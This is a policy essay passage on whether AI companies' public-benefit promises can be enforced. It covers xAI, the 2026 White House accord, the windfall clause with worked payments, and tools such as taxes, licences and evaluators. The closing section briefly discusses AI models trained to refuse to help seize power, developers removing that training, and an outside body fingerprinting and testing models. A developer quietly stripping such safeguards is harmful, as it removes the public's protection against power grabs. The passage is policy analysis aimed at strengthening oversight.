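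Elon Musk's xAI shows how easily a company can drop a public purpose. It registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own public mission. xAI's stated aim is to understand the universe, which doesn't commit it to sharing anything.

### The White House accord

The "morally binding" accord of September 2026 is the only one of these commitments that the heads of several rival companies signed together. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this.

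The accord contains no commitment on access or benefits. The closest it comes is an opening line about building "a positive future for the American people and the world". According to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), President Trump said separately that the executives had agreed to give more money to schools near their data centres or help to lower energy costs there. He also planned to appoint someone to oversee the accord and a committee of about ten people. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accept that turning it into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start".

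| Commitment | What it offers | To whom, and when | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Benefit in general | Humanity, once AGI exists | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | Income | The nonprofit, after very high returns | The nonprofit | The nonprofit and investors |
| The OpenAI Foundation's stake | Income and the power to appoint the board | The Foundation, now | The Foundation and two attorneys general | The Foundation and the company, within the officials' conditions |
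| Public wealth fund | Income | Americans, if Congress agrees | Nobody yet | Congress |
| Right to AI | Use of affordable AI | The public, if governments agree | Nobody yet | Governments |
| Claude's constitution | Refusal to help illegitimate seizures of power | Everyone, now | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's public-benefit status | Directors who weigh the public good | The public, now | Shareholders with $2 million in shares | Shareholders |
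| Meta's personal superintelligence | Use | Everyone, with no date | Nobody | Zuckerberg |
| White House accord | Safety checks | The public, now | Nobody with legal powers | The signatories |

The companies offer the public some income and a good deal of use. None of them offers the public a vote.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by O'Keefe, Cihon and other researchers connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a promise that would be harder to escape. An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to world output. In the paper's illustrative brackets, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher.

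Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly the present level, and the company makes $2 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the last $800 billion ($160 billion).

| Yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit | Payment per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% | 46 cents |
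| $2 trillion | $171 billion | 8.5% | $21 |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 31% | About $740 |

Signing the clause early has a low expected cost because profits large enough to trigger it are still unlikely. If a company thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making $2 trillion in a given year, and would owe $171 billion if it did, its expected cost for that year is $171 million. In return it may get a better reputation, an easier time hiring, and less hostility from governments. Once the profits arrive, signing would cost the full $171 billion, so a company that has not signed by then probably never will.

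The brackets leave some large gaps. Twenty companies that each made $100 billion in profit would owe nothing on a combined $2 trillion. A company could also keep its reported profit low by spending everything on more computers, or move the profit to a business that had not signed. Because the thresholds grow with world output, a single company making $2 trillion in an economy 100 times larger would also owe nothing. This last gap is the least worrying, because people in that economy might be rich anyway.

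Enforcement is a more serious problem. The clause could work well for a very profitable company, but one that earned a sixth of the world's output might be able to ignore a court or persuade a government to cancel the contract.

No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI's profit cap was the nearest equivalent, but it ended after six years, before the company had made a profit. OpenAI now funds some research on the underlying problem. According to OpenAI, its August 2026 grants went to 14 projects, including one by the Windfall Trust that will bring economists and policy experts together to study taxes, welfare and jobs under different AI scenarios.

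### Are these papers advertising?

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that OpenAI's proposals are marketing presented as policy. The proposed right to AI would have governments subsidise OpenAI's product and the power stations it needs. A public wealth fund that invested in AI companies would tie social spending to the industry's success, so voters who restrained the companies would also reduce their own income.

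Salvaggio's best evidence is OpenAI's response to a bill with rules similar to those in the 2026 paper, which recommends auditing, incident reporting and wider access. California's SB 1047, proposed in 2024, would have required outside audits and incident reports, protected whistleblowers, and set up a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI opposed the bill and urged the governor to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a single state making the rules, or to the details. But OpenAI could create ways for the public to influence its models without waiting for any law.

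He also describes an earlier promise that OpenAI could have kept without anyone else's help. The company said it would give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. By his account, the team got 1–2% before OpenAI dissolved it. There was no contract to enforce, and the researchers' main remedy was to resign.

Some outside experts were less harsh. One told Fortune that the paper deserved to be taken seriously as a way of setting the agenda. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, gave OpenAI credit for writing the ideas down but said most were not new, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

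The companies can reply that one firm acting alone may achieve little. If one developer gave away 20% of its income and its rivals gave nothing, it would have less to spend on chips, and the least generous company might end up in control. A law binding all developers would avoid this. Amodei makes a similar argument, calling voluntary action an easy choice but saying that some government action will also be necessary. He also thinks badly designed rules can backfire, which gives legislators a reason to listen to the people who build the technology.

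OpenAI likewise says that such choices belong to democratic institutions, and repeats this in its June proposal for federal regulation, *A blueprint for a federal framework*. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the proposal appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the week that Altman met congressional leaders. That timing suits a lobbying campaign, but a sincere proposal would also be most useful then.

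Competition is a reason a company might not share income unless its rivals do too. It is a poor excuse for keeping every decision inside the company, because letting outsiders inspect a model or appoint a director costs far less than a fifth of revenue. A company's record on particular bills is better evidence than its essays. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers, including Anthropic, to disclose their safety procedures. Those laws are fairly mild, and none requires a company to share income or technology.

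### Devices that bind before power shifts

Because of the commitment problem, a promise has to become enforceable while the people it protects can still enforce it. The available enforcement mechanisms secure different things.

| Device | What it could secure | Why it is hard to reverse | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Income for the public | Everyone who benefits will defend them | Companies move abroad, or the government stops caring about voters |
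| Public shares | Income, and control if the shares carry enough votes | The company no longer owns them | New shares dilute them, or a government sells them |
| Legal duties and licences | Supply of a particular product | Other people can sue, or make the product themselves | Courts lose their power |
| Outside evaluators | Knowledge of what the company has | The company can't make them forget what they saw | They can't publish, or can't stop anything |
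| Models trained to refuse | Protection against a seizure of power | The machines themselves won't cooperate | The developer retrains them, or the training never worked |

Licences look most useful for the ageing drug. Gilead licensed lenacapavir early, and an AI company could go further by signing licences now for any treatment it later invents and agreeing to hand over the manufacturing instructions as soon as regulators approve it. Factories that already had the instructions could keep producing the drug even if the company changed its mind. The company would give up little by promising this today, since nobody has the drug, and the licences would not give anyone access to dangerous AI.

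Licences would work less well for personal AI, because the developer runs it and can weaken it at any time. A law could require developers to offer the public a model no more than a set distance behind the one they use themselves, with exceptions for dangerous abilities. Only evaluators with access inside the company could tell whether it was complying. They would need the right to report a breach without the company's permission, which METR did not have when it studied Anthropic.

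Taxes and public shares could pay for either technology, but they leave the decisions with whoever runs the government. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US government agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with the leading developers and kept the rulebook private. Outsiders can't check whether either side is following it. If the government is part of the elite that wants to withhold a technology, giving it more shares could make matters worse. An independent fund with its own elected trustees would be safer.

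Using several devices helps less than it seems to if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose that a tax, a public shareholding and a licence each have a 30% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. But if the government stops obeying the courts in 20% of cases, and all three fail whenever it does, that chance is at least 20%, even though each device still has a 30% chance of failing.

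Training AI systems to refuse orders such as firing on protesters is valuable because the refusals might still work after the courts had failed. An army of such systems would protect elections, taxes and licences. But the company that trains a model to refuse can also remove that training, and some of the employees who would notice may be AI systems by then. Anthropic's constitution would bind Anthropic more tightly if the company could not change this part of the training on its own. An outside body could hold a fingerprint of each approved model and test whether the model still refuses. Anyone who wanted to use a changed version in an army, a ministry or the company itself would need that body's agreement.
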